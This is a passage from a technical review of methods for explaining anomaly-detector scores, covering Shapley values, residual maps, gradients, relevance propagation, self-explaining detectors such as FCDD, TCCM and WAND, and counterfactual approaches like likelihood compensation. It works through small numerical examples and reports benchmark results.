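Takeishi and Kawahara's main experiment used six datasets with 6 to 274 features, and four detectors for each. Two detectors used variational autoencoders, one used a Gaussian mixture model, and one combined an autoencoder with a Gaussian mixture. They altered one feature of normal test inputs, moving it by one to two standard deviations or flipping it if it was binary. They then scored each explanation by the reciprocal of the altered feature's rank, so a feature ranked first scores 1 and a feature ranked second scores 1/2. The table gives the median and lower quartile over the 24 dataset-detector pairs.

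| Method | Replacement values | Median | Lower quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeishi and Kawahara's method | Values that minimise the score | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Kernel SHAP | Eight nearest training records | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | Training mean | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Kernel SHAP | Eight cluster centres | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The two Kernel SHAP rows differ only in their background records, yet one median is double the other. The new method's main advantage is that it rarely fails badly, as the lower quartiles show. Even so, it scored between 0.17 and 0.37 for the combined detector on the three datasets with the most features.

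Plain residuals also performed well where they were available. For the variational autoencoder's reconstruction error, residuals scored about 0.81 on average across the six datasets, and the new method scored about 0.83. The new method improved more on one-feature-at-a-time explanations with the Gaussian mixture, where the alternative scored each feature by its own distribution and so missed broken relationships between features.

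Takeishi and Kawahara did not know the causes of the real anomalies. As a substitute, they trained a classifier on labelled normal and abnormal records, explained it with Kernel SHAP, and treated the top feature as the correct answer when it ranked clearly above the rest. Only three datasets had enough such cases. The new method matched the classifier's explanation fairly well on two of them, but scored 0.14 or less with every detector on the third, a chemistry dataset called Musk. This test is hard to interpret because the supposed correct answer comes from explaining a different model and depends on a separate background set. Takeishi and Kawahara suggest using several explanation methods together.

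A simpler method in the same study uses the distance each feature moves towards normality as the explanation itself. It did much better on Musk, with scores of about 0.64.

When applied to images, the search can produce adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that exploit a weakness of the network. Tritscher and colleagues ran it on the image of the bent wire, keeping part of the image fixed and letting the rest change. The result had a low anomaly score but looked identical to the original, with the wire still bent. The search also produced adversarial examples when they used it to make a reference for integrated gradients, although the resulting explanations located the defects better than those from any other reference they tried.

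Whether this counts against faithfulness depends on what the explanation is supposed to convey. The detector gives the altered image a low score, so the replacement values are faithful to its calculations. But a reader will assume that the reference shows intact mesh. The explanation actually describes the difference between two images of a bent wire that look the same, and Tritscher and colleagues consider its meaning unclear.

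They suggest restricting the search to plausible inputs. Their research group, the Data Science Chair at the University of Würzburg, has since turned to generative models (*Our Paper "Generative Inpainting for Shapley-Value-Based Anomaly Explanation" was accepted*, 2024). A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, supplies the replacement values. This amounts to conditional sampling for data too complex to describe with a formula. It should give more realistic composites, but errors in the diffusion model become part of the explanation, and the model may not continue a mesh well if the visible part is already broken.

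### Leaving features out instead of replacing them

An explainer needs no replacement values if it has a separate score for every set of features. Blum and colleagues use such scores in the simulation described earlier. They give each set of sensors $K$ the value $v(K)=-\ln f_K(x_K)$, where $f_K$ is the normal density of those sensors' readings alone. Their Shapley test still flags the healthy sensor as faulty almost every time once the other sensor's fault is large.

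Sensor 1 is falsely blamed because, when it enters second, the explainer predicts its value from sensor 2's faulty reading. Suppose the sensors have standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation 0.8, sensor 1 reads its mean, and sensor 2 is too high by $10\sigma$. If sensor 1 enters first, its reading adds only a constant. If it enters second, sensor 2's reading implies that sensor 1 should be $8\sigma$ above its mean. The remaining uncertainty about sensor 1 is only $0.6\sigma$, so it appears to be 13.3 standard deviations too low. This adds $13.3^2/2\approx 89$, and the average over the two orders is about 44. Realistic replacement values would not help, because the calculation doesn't use any.

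Their simpler test scores each sensor by its own reading, keeping a single term of the Shapley formula, $v(x_i)=-\ln f_i(x_i)$. Sensor 2's reading does not appear in sensor 1's term, so a fault in sensor 2 cannot affect the verdict on sensor 1. The two tests agree when the sensors are independent, because the joint density is then the product of the individual densities. Its logarithm is a sum, so adding sensor $i$ to any set adds exactly $v(x_i)$. The simpler test requires one learned density per sensor, while the Shapley value requires one for each of the roughly $2^N$ subsets of the $N$ sensors.

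Fang and Blum (2026) prove in a follow-up, *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, that the Shapley test makes fewer errors than the single term when two dependent sensors have a correlation close to 1. They assume that only sensor 1 can be faulty and that a fault adds a known constant $A$ to its reading. Their value for a set is the log-likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the readings are with and without the fault. At that correlation, the sensors share most of their normal variation, so sensor 2's reading helps separate the fault from that variation.

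The advantage can be large. With $A=2\sigma$, a correlation of 0.8 and faults in half of the cases, their formulas give an error rate of 15.9 per cent for the single term and about 5.8 per cent for the Shapley test.

Fang and Blum also state that the Shapley test is worse when the correlation is close to −1, but this cannot be right in their model. Reversing the sign of sensor 2's readings turns a correlation of −0.8 into 0.8 and leaves every decision of both tests unchanged. Their proof assumes that a coefficient is positive, but it has the same sign as the correlation.

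The two papers differ in whether any sensor is known to be healthy. In the 2026 model, sensor 2 is always healthy, so its reading reliably indicates what sensor 1 should show. With a detector trained only on normal data, no sensor is guaranteed to be healthy, as in the 2025 model.

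## Reading the explanation from inside the network

An explainer with access to the detector's internals can avoid composite inputs. With an autoencoder, it can start from the residuals, which the detector has already computed when it flags an input as anomalous.

### What a residual map gets right and wrong

The squared residuals add up to the reconstruction error, so a residual map shows exactly which terms make up the score, without a reference or sampling.

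For a linear autoencoder, residuals are faithful in a second sense. If the matrix $B$ projects an input onto the subspace of normal data, the score and its gradient are

$$s(x)=x^{\mathsf T}(I-B)x,\qquad \nabla s(x)=2(I-B)x=2(x-\hat{x}).$$

The signed residual of a feature is therefore half the slope of the score with respect to that feature. At (3, 1) the residuals are (1, −1) and the slopes are (2, −2). Squaring the residuals for display removes their signs, so the reader can no longer tell that raising sensor 2 would lower the score.

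A squared residual does not measure how much of the score would disappear if someone corrected the feature. Replacing sensor 1's reading of 3 with its reconstruction, 2, lowers the score from 2 to 0.5. That is a drop of 1.5, although the squared residual is only 1. Correcting sensor 2 gives the same drop, so the two drops add up to 3, which is more than the entire score. The reason is that correcting one reading also moves the mean, and this shrinks the other sensor's residual. For any linear autoencoder of this kind, replacing feature $i$ with its reconstruction lowers the score by

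$$(1+B_{ii})\,(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2,$$

where $B_{ii}$, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the feature's own value in its reconstruction.

A residual map also does not reliably locate the abnormal value. Suppose that $n$ sensors measure the same quantity, the detector reconstructs each reading as the mean of them all, and one sensor fails. The healthy sensors together account for $1/n$ of the total squared residual, which is half the score with two sensors but only a tenth with ten, so the map becomes sharper as redundancy increases.

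Squared residuals can single out the wrong feature when features have unequal scales. Suppose sensor 1 reports in units that double its readings, so that normal data lie on the line $x_1=2x_2$, and the true reading is (2, 1). Sensor 1 breaks and reads 7. The nearest point on the line to (7, 1) is (6, 3), so the residuals are (1, −2) and the squared residuals are 1 and 4. Sensor 2, which is working, gets 80 per cent of the score. It would get the same share for any other anomaly, because every residual is perpendicular to the line. Standardising the features before training would change the split to 50:50, which still would not depend on which sensor broke. Something similar may have happened in Takeishi's test on vehicles, where altering a car's weight produced the largest residual in its engine size.

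### Gradients and what they multiply

The gradient can explain any differentiable score, including scores without residuals. The table gives three gradient-based explanations of the two-sensor detector.

| Input | Score | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | (2, −2) | (6, −2) | (3, −1) |
| (103, 101) | 2 | (2, −2) | (206, −202) | (103, −101) |
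| (5, 5) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The detector scores the first two inputs identically, but only the plain gradient is the same for both. Multiplying the gradient by the input makes the explanation depend on the level of the readings, which the detector ignores. Because the score is quadratic, the product adds up to 4 rather than 2, and it is exactly twice the integrated gradients from (0, 0). People who multiply the gradient by the input to tidy up a heatmap are therefore using zero as a reference, even if they don't intend to.

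Software approximates the integral in integrated gradients with a finite number of steps. With 50 steps, each using the gradient at its starting point, the attributions for (3, 1) add up to 1.96 instead of 2. The shortfall measures the numerical error and can help in choosing the number of steps, but it doesn't indicate whether the reference was sensible.

Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018), in *Towards Explaining Anomalies*, point out that the gradient does not reflect how abnormal an input is if the score is the plain distance from a centre. It has length 1 everywhere, so an input 2 units away and one 200 units away get equally strong explanations. (The squared distance that Deep SVDD uses doesn't have this problem in feature space, since its gradient there grows with distance.)

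The gradient can also vanish at an anomaly. Kauffmann and colleagues point to inputs between two clusters of normal data. Suppose the clusters sit at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the score measures the distance to the nearer one, with a smooth transition between them. At (2, 0), moving left or right approaches a cluster, so the score peaks along that line and its slope is zero. The slope is also zero in the vertical direction, because the point is level with both clusters. The gradient is therefore (0, 0), even though the input is clearly abnormal. This correctly describes the effect of tiny changes, but it doesn't help answer the operator's question, and it is identical to the zero gradient at the normal input (5, 5).

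In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020) computed gradient heatmaps on images for a hypersphere classifier, a relative of Deep SVDD that also trains on examples of anomalies. Most of the heatmaps were blobs in the middle of the picture, wherever the object was. The researchers judged the heatmaps by eye, so their result is evidence that the heatmaps were unhelpful, but not that the gradients were wrong.

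### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation replaces the slope with a division of the score itself:

1. Run the input through the network and store the activation $a_j$ of every neuron.
2. Give the output neuron a relevance equal to the score.
3. Divide the relevance $R_k$ of each neuron $k$ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributes to its input:

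$$R_j=\sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'}a_{j'}w_{j'k}}\,R_k ,$$

where $w_{jk}$ is the weight of the connection from $j$ to $k$.

4. Repeat layer by layer until the relevance reaches the input features.

The two-sensor detector can run as a network with one hidden neuron, $h=x_1-x_2$, followed by $s=h^2/2$. At (3, 1), $h$ is 2 and the score is also 2, all of which is assigned to $h$ as relevance. The sensors contribute 3 and −1 to $h$, so their relevances are 3 and −1.

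The fraction becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel, so implementers often add a small constant to the denominator, which absorbs some of the relevance, or share the relevance among the positive contributions only. The positive-only rule gives (2, 0) for the same network and input.

Deep Taylor decomposition offers a way to derive such rules instead of choosing them by taste. A Taylor expansion approximates a function $f$ near a point $\tilde{x}$ by its value and slopes there. If $\tilde{x}$ is a root, meaning that $f(\tilde{x})=0$, the linear terms

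$$R_i=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde{x})\cdot(x_i-\tilde{x}_i)$$

divide $f(x)$ among the features, as long as the higher-order terms are small. Kauffmann and colleagues list two practical objections to doing this for a whole model at once. Finding a root near the input takes time, and the root can jump from one cluster to another when the input barely moves, so nearly identical inputs get different explanations.

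The problem is worse for reconstruction error, which can't be negative and is therefore at its minimum wherever it is zero. All its slopes are zero at those points, so a Taylor expansion around one of them gives every feature an attribution of zero and leaves the entire score in the higher-order terms.

Deep Taylor decomposition avoids this by expanding each neuron separately. The neuron $h=x_1-x_2$ is linear, so it has non-zero slopes at its roots, which are all the points $(c,c)$. (The squaring step after it still has zero slope at its root, but it has only one input, which takes all the relevance.) Three standard propagation rules correspond to three roots:

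| Rule for dividing the relevance of $h$ | Root it corresponds to at (3, 1) | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to signed contributions | (0, 0) | (3, −1) |
| Among positive contributions only | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| In proportion to squared weights | (2, 2), the nearest root | (1, 1) |

These are the same attributions that Shapley values and integrated gradients gave with those three points as references. An engineer who uses relevance propagation to avoid choosing a reference still ends up with one, because the propagation rule implies it. In a deep network, the rule implies a separate reference at every neuron, and nobody can inspect these as they could a reference image.

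In exchange, the method is fast. It takes about as much computation as one gradient, an amount proportional to the number of connections in the network, while integrated gradients need a gradient at every step of the path.

### A one-class SVM as distances and a soft minimum

Relevance propagation needs layers, and some detectors have none. Kauffmann and colleagues show how to supply them for the one-class support vector machine (SVM), a classical detector that keeps a subset of the training points, its support vectors $u_j$, and compares each new input with them. Its output is

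$$g(x)=\sum_j \alpha_j\, e^{-\|x-u_j\|^2/2\sigma^2},$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the weight of a support vector and $\sigma$ is the width of the kernel. This output is high for normal inputs and approaches zero for abnormal ones. Forty widths away from the nearest support vector it is about $e^{-800}$, which ordinary double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, along with its gradient.

Kauffmann and colleagues therefore explain $o(x)=-\log g(x)$, which ranks inputs in the opposite order and keeps growing with distance. They rewrite it as a network with two layers:

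$$h_j=\frac{\|x-u_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}-\log\alpha_j,\qquad o=-\log\sum_j e^{-h_j}.$$

The first layer computes one effective distance per support vector. The second takes a soft minimum of these distances, which is close to the smallest one when one support vector is much nearer than the rest. A minimum is suitable because an image is normal if it resembles any known aeroplane, so an outlier has to be far from even the nearest one.

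The relevance then travels back in two steps. The soft minimum passes the score to the support vectors in shares $p_j=e^{-h_j}/\sum_{j'}e^{-h_{j'}}$, so the nearest ones get most of it. Each support vector then passes its part to the features according to their squared differences from it:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{(x_i-u_{ji})^2}{\|x-u_j\|^2}\cdot p_j\cdot\min\!\Bigl(o,\ \frac{\|x-u_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Bigr).$$

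In this example, the support vectors are at (0, 0) and (4, 0), each with weight 1, the width is 1, and the input is (1, 3).

| Support vector | Effective distance | Share $p_j$ | Relevance | Part for feature 1 | Part for feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5 | 0.982 | 4.89 | 0.49 | 4.40 |
| (4, 0) | 9 | 0.018 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Total | | | 4.98 | 0.53 | 4.45 |

The score is 4.98, just under the smaller distance. The input differs from the support vector at (0, 0) by 1 in the first feature and 3 in the second, so the relevance of that support vector splits between the features in the ratio 1 to 9. At (2, 0), where the gradient was zero, the same formula gives relevances of (1.31, 0), which add up to the score at that point and correctly identify the horizontal position as the abnormal part.

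The attributions do not always add up to the score. In a trained one-class SVM, the weights sum to 1, and the term $-\log\alpha_j$ is a constant that does not belong to any feature. If the weights in the example are each 1/2, the score rises to 5.67, but the attributions sum to only 5.01.

The formula amounts to integrated gradients with every support vector as a reference, weighted by its closeness to the input. Nobody has to choose a reference, because the support vectors are part of the trained model. In the two-sensor example, suppose the support vectors are spread evenly along the line from (0.5, 0.5) to (3.5, 3.5). When the input is (3, 1), the contributions from support vectors on either side of (2, 2) balance out, and both sensors get equal relevance.

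Kauffmann and colleagues tested the faithfulness of explanations on small colour photographs. They trained one-class SVMs on 30,000 patches of 7 by 7 pixels, summed the scores of all the patches in an image, and measured how fast the total fell as they removed pixels in order of relevance. Overwriting a pixel can create a new anomaly, so they instead deleted it from every comparison with a support vector. Deep Taylor relevances lowered the score fastest for every kernel tested. Squared differences from the nearest support vector came closer to this result than gradients did, and an edge detector performed poorly. The test suits Deep Taylor because it deletes exactly the differences that the method's formula divides up, and it did not include LIME or SHAP.

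Another experiment used an SVM trained on neutral online comments. In a sarcastic insult, the most relevant word was "fantastic", because it seldom appeared in neutral comments. Common words missing from the comment, such as "the" and "to", also received relevance. Such an explanation is faithful to a detector that compares word lists, but a reader could easily take the relevance of "fantastic" as a sign that the detector understands sarcasm.

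The same rewriting applies to support vector data description with a Gaussian kernel, the ancestor of Deep SVDD, because it is equivalent to the model already rewritten. *Unsupervised Detection and Explanation of Latent-class Contextual Anomalies* (Kauffmann, Montavon and colleagues, 2018) uses this rewriting to explain unusual readings in oil exploration data.

Deep SVDD already has layers, but its centre $c$ complicates the proportional rule. Suppose that one component of the network's output is 5 and the centre's is 4, so the squared difference is 1. The rule gives 5 to the network and −4 to the centre, so the features receive five times the component's share of the score. Passing the whole 1 to the network restores the sum, but it is then divided among the features according to how they produced the 5 rather than the difference from 4.

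### The path around the network

An autoencoder has a similar difficulty with larger consequences, because its score uses the input twice. The features pass through the encoder and decoder to produce $\hat{x}$, and they also go straight to the end, where the detector subtracts $\hat{x}$ from them. With $r=x-\hat{x}$ for the residuals and $J$ for the matrix of slopes $\partial\hat{x}_i/\partial x_j$, the gradient of the score is

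$$\nabla s=\underbrace{2r}_{\text{direct path}}-\underbrace{2J^{\mathsf T}r}_{\text{through the network}} .$$

In the two-sensor detector, every entry of $J$ is 1/2 because each reconstruction is the mean of both readings. At (3, 1) the residuals are (1, −1), so $J^{\mathsf T}r=(0,0)$. The whole gradient, (2, −2), comes from the direct path. Code that holds the direct path constant computes a gradient of zero at every input.

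The mistake is easy to make. During training, the input is also the target for the network's output, and treating the target as a constant is harmless because training adjusts only the weights. If the explanation code reuses that set-up, with the target stored as a separate copy, it omits the direct path without any error message.

The same cancellation can occur with any number of sensors. If an autoencoder maps every input to the nearest point on the surface formed by its possible outputs, the residual $r$ is at right angles to that surface. A small change in the input can only move the reconstruction along the surface, which does not change its distance from a fixed target to first order, so $J^{\mathsf T}r$ is zero. Trained autoencoders only approximate such a projection, so the truncated gradient will usually be small rather than zero, and what remains reflects errors in the approximation.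 A heatmap scaled to its own maximum would show these errors as prominently as a real explanation.

Relevance propagation produces the same cancellation. Sensor 1's residual is $3-2=1$, and the proportional rule sends 3 along the direct path and −2 to the reconstruction. Sensor 2's residual is $1-2=-1$, and the rule sends −1 along the direct path and 2 to the reconstruction. Each reconstruction passes three quarters of its relevance to sensor 1 and one quarter to sensor 2, in proportion to their readings.

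| Route | Relevance for sensor 1 | Relevance for sensor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 3 | −1 |
| Through the reconstruction of sensor 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Through the reconstruction of sensor 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 3 | −1 |

Without the direct path, both sensors again get zero.

An implementer can avoid the zeros by giving each reconstruction the whole squared residual as its starting relevance. Both reconstructions then start with 1, and the sensors receive (1.5, 0.5), which adds up to 2 and passes the sum check. But (1.5, 0.5) is also the attribution for the reconstruction itself, which happens to be 2. It shows how the readings produced the mean and nothing about their disagreement. At (103, 101), the attribution changes to (1.01, 0.99), although the disagreement is the same.

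The remedy is to treat the subtraction and the squaring as the last layers of the network and propagate the gradient back to the input along both paths. Comparing the scores at two nearby inputs can then catch a mistake in the gradient. Raising sensor 1 from 3 to 3.01 raises the score from 2 to about 2.02, so the gradient for sensor 1 must be close to 2, and a value of zero is wrong.

### Detectors with a score that divides by design

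All these difficulties arise because the explainer has to divide a score that was not designed to be divided. An alternative is to build a detector whose score is already a sum over features or regions.

Liznerski and colleagues did this for images with fully convolutional data description, or FCDD. They removed the fully connected layers from a one-class network and kept only convolution and pooling layers. The output is then a small grid $\phi(X)$ instead of a vector, and each cell of the grid depends only on a limited patch of the image $X$, called its receptive field. The heatmap and the score are

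$$A(X)=\sqrt{\phi(X)^2+1}-1,\qquad s(X)=\sum_{\text{cells}}A(X),$$

with the operations in the first formula applied to each cell. Every cell is non-negative, so a cell's value is exactly its share of the score, and its share can come only from its own patch.

The explanation is exact only down to the size of a patch. To get a full-resolution heatmap, FCDD spreads each cell's value over its receptive field with a Gaussian, because a pixel's influence tends to fade with distance from the centre. The width of the Gaussian is a setting that does not affect the detector's score.

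Liznerski and colleagues compared the full-resolution heatmaps with hand-drawn defect outlines in MVTec-AD, a set of photographs of 15 kinds of manufactured objects and materials. They used the pixel-wise area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 1 if every defective pixel scores above every intact one and 0.5 for a random heatmap. FCDD averaged 0.92, compared with 0.89 for the best earlier methods in the comparison and 0.82 and 0.86 for the error maps of two autoencoders. Adding three to eight real defects per object, with their outlines, to the training data raised FCDD's result to 0.96. These figures measure the heatmaps' correctness rather than their faithfulness to the detector. Widening the Gaussian curve from 4 to 14 pixels, for example, raised the AUC from 0.86 to 0.92 without changing what the detector computed.

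They left out LIME because, they said, it wasn't designed for anomaly detection and had performed poorly, but they gave no figures. Their heatmap comparison used gradients and autoencoder error maps, so it doesn't show any advantage over model-agnostic explainers.

The loss in detection accuracy was small. The table compares FCDD with the hypersphere classifier, which has no restriction on its layers, and with an ordinary autoencoder. The figures are whole-image AUCs for recognising images from classes other than the normal one.

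| Dataset | FCDD | Hypersphere classifier | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| ImageNet (30 classes) | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.56 |

The autoencoder trained only on normal images, while the other two also trained on a large collection of unrelated images that stood in for anomalies. Unrelated photographs help little with manufacturing defects, so for those Liznerski and colleagues pasted coloured blobs onto normal images. Someone who replaces an autoencoder with FCDD therefore has to find or create anomalies to train on.

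A more basic limitation is that the score can't depend on a relationship between two regions unless a single receptive field covers both. An intact part on the wrong side of the image may therefore be scored as normal. Enlarging the receptive field eases this limitation but blurs the explanation. In a test with a different set of networks, the pixel-wise AUC on MVTec-AD fell from 0.88 to 0.75 as the receptive field grew from a sixteenth of the image to all of it.

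For tables of data, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching*, took an idea from generative models that learn to move points from one distribution to another. Their detector, time-conditioned contraction matching (TCCM), trains a network $f$ on normal data to output the arrow from each input $z$ to the origin, which is $-z$. The network also receives a time value $t$, which the detector fixes at 1 when scoring. The score is the length of the error,

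$$s(z)=\|f(z,t)+z\|,$$

and the absolute values of the error's components serve as the explanation. On 47 datasets from the ADBench collection, TCCM had the best average rank among 45 detectors, 5.7 by AUC. On the largest dataset it took 1.5 seconds to score the test data, against more than 13 hours for the runner-up.

The explanation that Li and colleagues present as a faithful reflection of the model's internal reasoning has the same weakness as an autoencoder's residuals. Here $-f(z,t)$ acts as the reconstruction, and the components of the error are its residuals. Every output of $f$ can depend on every feature, so an abnormal value in one feature can cause errors in healthy ones. The absolute values of the components also do not add up to the score, which is the length of the error. An error of (3, 4) has a score of 5, but its absolute values sum to 7. Only the squares, 9 and 16, add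 up correctly, to the square of the score.

In *Evaluating the Intrinsic Interpretability of Time-Conditioned Contraction Matching*, Szekeres-Kovács (2026) compared TCCM's own explanations with Kernel SHAP applied to the same score. For each of four datasets, the study ranked features under both methods by the average size of their attributions over thousands of high-scoring inputs. It then compared the two rankings using rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of a ranking. Szekeres-Kovács describes 1 as the value for identical rankings, but the calculation stops at the tenth feature, so the maximum is 0.65. The last column of the table gives the average for two random orderings, calculated from the same formula.

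| Dataset | Features | Overlap of TCCM and SHAP | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma-ray telescope | 10 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Forest cover | 10 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Network attacks | 290 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Faces | 39 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

On the first two datasets, the agreement is only moderately better than chance. On network attacks, it is far better than chance, even though the figure is lower. On faces, where baldness counted as the anomaly, it is no better than chance. TCCM's top features were arched eyebrows, a fringe and blurriness, while SHAP's were chubbiness, grey hair and a double chin. SHAP's list looks more sensible, but TCCM detected baldness poorly, with an AUC of 0.64, so a faithful explanation of its output might well look odd.

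When the two explanations disagree, both may still be faithful, since residuals and Shapley values measure different things. But the disagreement means that a user can't simply replace SHAP with a built-in explanation.

Diop (2026), in *Witnesses Explain Anomalies*, did test a built-in explanation for faithfulness. The detector, WAND, is not a deep one. It projects the data onto about a thousand random directions and onto each feature separately, and it looks for points that lie unusually far from the median of a projection. Such a direction is a "witness" against the point. The attribution to feature $j$ of point $x$ is

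$$a_j=\sum_k \gamma_k\,|u_{kj}|\,|x_j-m_j| ,$$

where $\gamma_k$ is the amount that direction $u_k$ contributes to the score and $m_j$ is the feature's median. Since scoring has already produced all these quantities, the explanation needs no further queries. WAND can also produce a gradient-based version.

Diop applied SHAP and LIME to the WAND score and compared them with WAND's own explanations in two ways. On simulated data with known causes, Diop used an attribution AUC to measure how consistently the altered features ranked above the others. Some of these anomalies had unusual values in individual features, while others broke the correlations between features. On 33 real datasets, Diop replaced the top-ranked features with their medians, then restored them. The changes in score were combined into a faithfulness measure with a maximum of 1, on which random rankings scored about zero.

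| Explanation | AUC: unusual values | AUC: broken correlations | Faithfulness | Queries per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAND, witnesses | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0 |
| WAND, gradients | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0 |
| SHAP on WAND | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 9,745 |
| LIME on WAND | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 600 |
| Isolation Forest's own | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0 |

WAND's explanations did better than SHAP's in every column. However, the faithfulness test favours WAND because it replaces features with the same medians that the witness formula uses to measure deviations. For broken correlations, WAND's lead over SHAP is slight and no method does well.

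The last row shows that built-in explanations are not necessarily reliable. Isolation Forest, a popular detector made of random decision trees, can provide an attribution from the positions of its splits, but this attribution was no better than guessing.

Using the median also brings back the problem of choosing a reference. A direction that exposes (3, 1) has weights of equal size on the two sensors, so the sensors get equal attributions if both medians are 2, but sensor 1 gets all of the attribution if both medians are 1.

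WAND detects anomalies reasonably well. Its average AUC on the 47 ADBench datasets was 0.777, with the best average rank among 17 shallow detectors, although its lead over the next few was not statistically significant. Diop also tried deep detectors on 16 of the datasets. WAND and a variational autoencoder both reached 0.821, Deep SVDD 0.798 and an ordinary autoencoder 0.790. Isolation Forest, which had the least faithful built-in explanation, beat them all with 0.854. All of these detectors were trained on data that contained unlabelled anomalies, which is a disadvantage for those meant to learn from clean data.

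Some detectors described as interpretable do not provide attributions. In *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection*, "interpretable" refers to a spherical decision boundary whose centre and radius can be read off the network's last layer. This makes the boundary easier to inspect but does not connect it to any input feature. Klüttermann, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *FoMo-X*, add outputs for anomaly severity and model uncertainty to a detector pretrained on simulated datasets, and state that these are not feature attributions. An operator could use them to decide which alarm to investigate first, but not which sensor to check.

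Switching to a self-explaining detector also changes which inputs are flagged. The operator has to set a new threshold and measure the false alarms again, and the new detector's explanations do not apply to alarms that the old one raised. If the new detector gives a low score to an input that the old one flagged, it raises no alarm to explain, and the engineer still needs a post-hoc explanation of the old detector.

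## Searching for the nearest input the detector accepts

All the methods so far ask which features raised the score, and each needs some rule for dividing it. An engineer can also ask what would have to differ for the flagged input to pass as normal. The answer is a second input, as close as possible to the first, that the detector accepts. This is a counterfactual explanation. In symbols, with score $s$, threshold $t$ and some measure of distance $D$, the task is to find

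$$\min_{z}\ D(x,z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s(z)\le t .$$

Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) argue in *DeepAID* that, for detectors trained only on normal data, it makes sense to ask why an anomaly does not count as normal. An explanation of a classifier trained on labelled attacks can address why it put an input in the attack class, but an unsupervised detector has no attack class and only measures how far an input departs from normal data.

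Takeishi and Kawahara also searched for low-scoring inputs, but mainly to supply replacement values for computing Shapley values. Here the search result is itself the explanation. Querying the detector once shows whether it accepts the proposed input, but not whether it would also accept a closer one.

### Likelihood compensation

Idé and Abe developed likelihood compensation for detectors that compare a prediction $f(x)$ with a separate observation $y$. Unlike LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients applied to the signed deviation, it takes the observation into account, by looking for a correction $\delta$ to the input that would make the observation likely:

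$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{\bigl[y-f(x+\delta)\bigr]^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2+\nu\|\delta\|_1 .$$

If prediction errors are Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2(x)$, the first term is the negative log-likelihood of $y$ up to a constant. The other two terms keep the correction small, and the last one also sets minor corrections to exactly zero. The attribution to feature $i$ is $\delta_i$, in the feature's own units.

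Idé and Abe call $\delta$ a horizontal deviation. On a graph of $f$, the usual deviation is the vertical gap between the observation and the curve. Likelihood compensation keeps the observed value fixed and shifts the input until the curve reaches that value. Idé and colleagues illustrate this with a hat-shaped function of two features that peaks at the origin and is about 0.10 at the input (1, 0). If the observation is 0.2, the curve reaches it at $x_1=0.66$, so the correction is −0.34 when the penalties are negligible. If the observation is 0, the curve reaches it at $x_1=1.41$, and the correction is +0.41. LIME gives the local slope, −0.29, in both cases.

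The curve may never reach the observed value. The hat's peak is about 0.32, so for an observation of 0.5 the search moves to the peak and stops, with a correction of −1. The corrected input still does not fit the observation, so a user should check the remaining deviation as well as $\delta$.

The search needs no gradients from inside the model:

1. Start with $\delta$ close to zero. Nudge each feature of $x+\delta$ by small random amounts, query the model, and average the resulting slopes. Idé and Abe found ten nudges per feature sufficient.
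2. Take a step of size $\kappa$ in the direction that improves the fit,

$$\phi=(1-\kappa\lambda)\,\delta+\kappa\,\frac{y-f(x+\delta)}{\sigma^2(x)}\,\nabla f(x+\delta),$$

using the estimated slopes for $\nabla f$.

3. Move every component of $\phi$ towards zero by $\kappa\nu$, and set it to zero if it is smaller than that. The result is the new $\delta$.
4. Repeat with a slightly smaller step until $\delta$ settles.

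The method does not use training data, but it needs an estimate of $\sigma^2(x)$. Idé and Abe compute this from the model's errors on other test records, giving more weight to records similar to $x$. With very few records, the user has to supply a constant instead.

In the earlier example with $f(x)=2x_1+x_2$, the prediction at (1, 1) is 3. If the observation is also 3, the correction is zero. If the observation is 10 and the only penalty is a very weak squared one, the correction is (2.8, 1.4), which raises the prediction by the missing 7. With $\sigma^2=1$, $\lambda=0.5$ and $\nu=0.1$, the correction shrinks to (2.56, 1.18) and leaves a deviation of 0.69.

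The size and sign of the correction now depend on the observation, but the ranking of the features does not have to. For a linear model with only the squared penalty, the correction is the list of slopes multiplied by one common factor, so it ranks the features as LIME would. The rankings were also similar for non-linear models. Idé and Abe took the five largest outliers from each of three regression datasets and compared the top quarter of the features under both methods. The average overlap was 80 per cent for Boston house prices, 100 per cent for California house prices and 90 per cent for diabetes progression. Likelihood compensation therefore often identifies the same features as LIME, but adds the direction and size of a correction.

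It also attributes the whole discrepancy to the inputs. Suppose a model predicts sensor 1 from sensor 2, and the readings are (3, 1). Then $y$ is 3, the prediction is 1, and the correction is to raise sensor 2 by 2. If the model instead predicts sensor 2 from sensor 1, the correction is to lower sensor 1 by 2. In both cases, none of the discrepancy is attributed to the sensor being predicted. Idé and Abe reply that $\sigma^2$ allows for ordinary errors in $y$, and that the problem is ill-posed for any method if the error in $y$ is much larger.

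### A holiday in an office building

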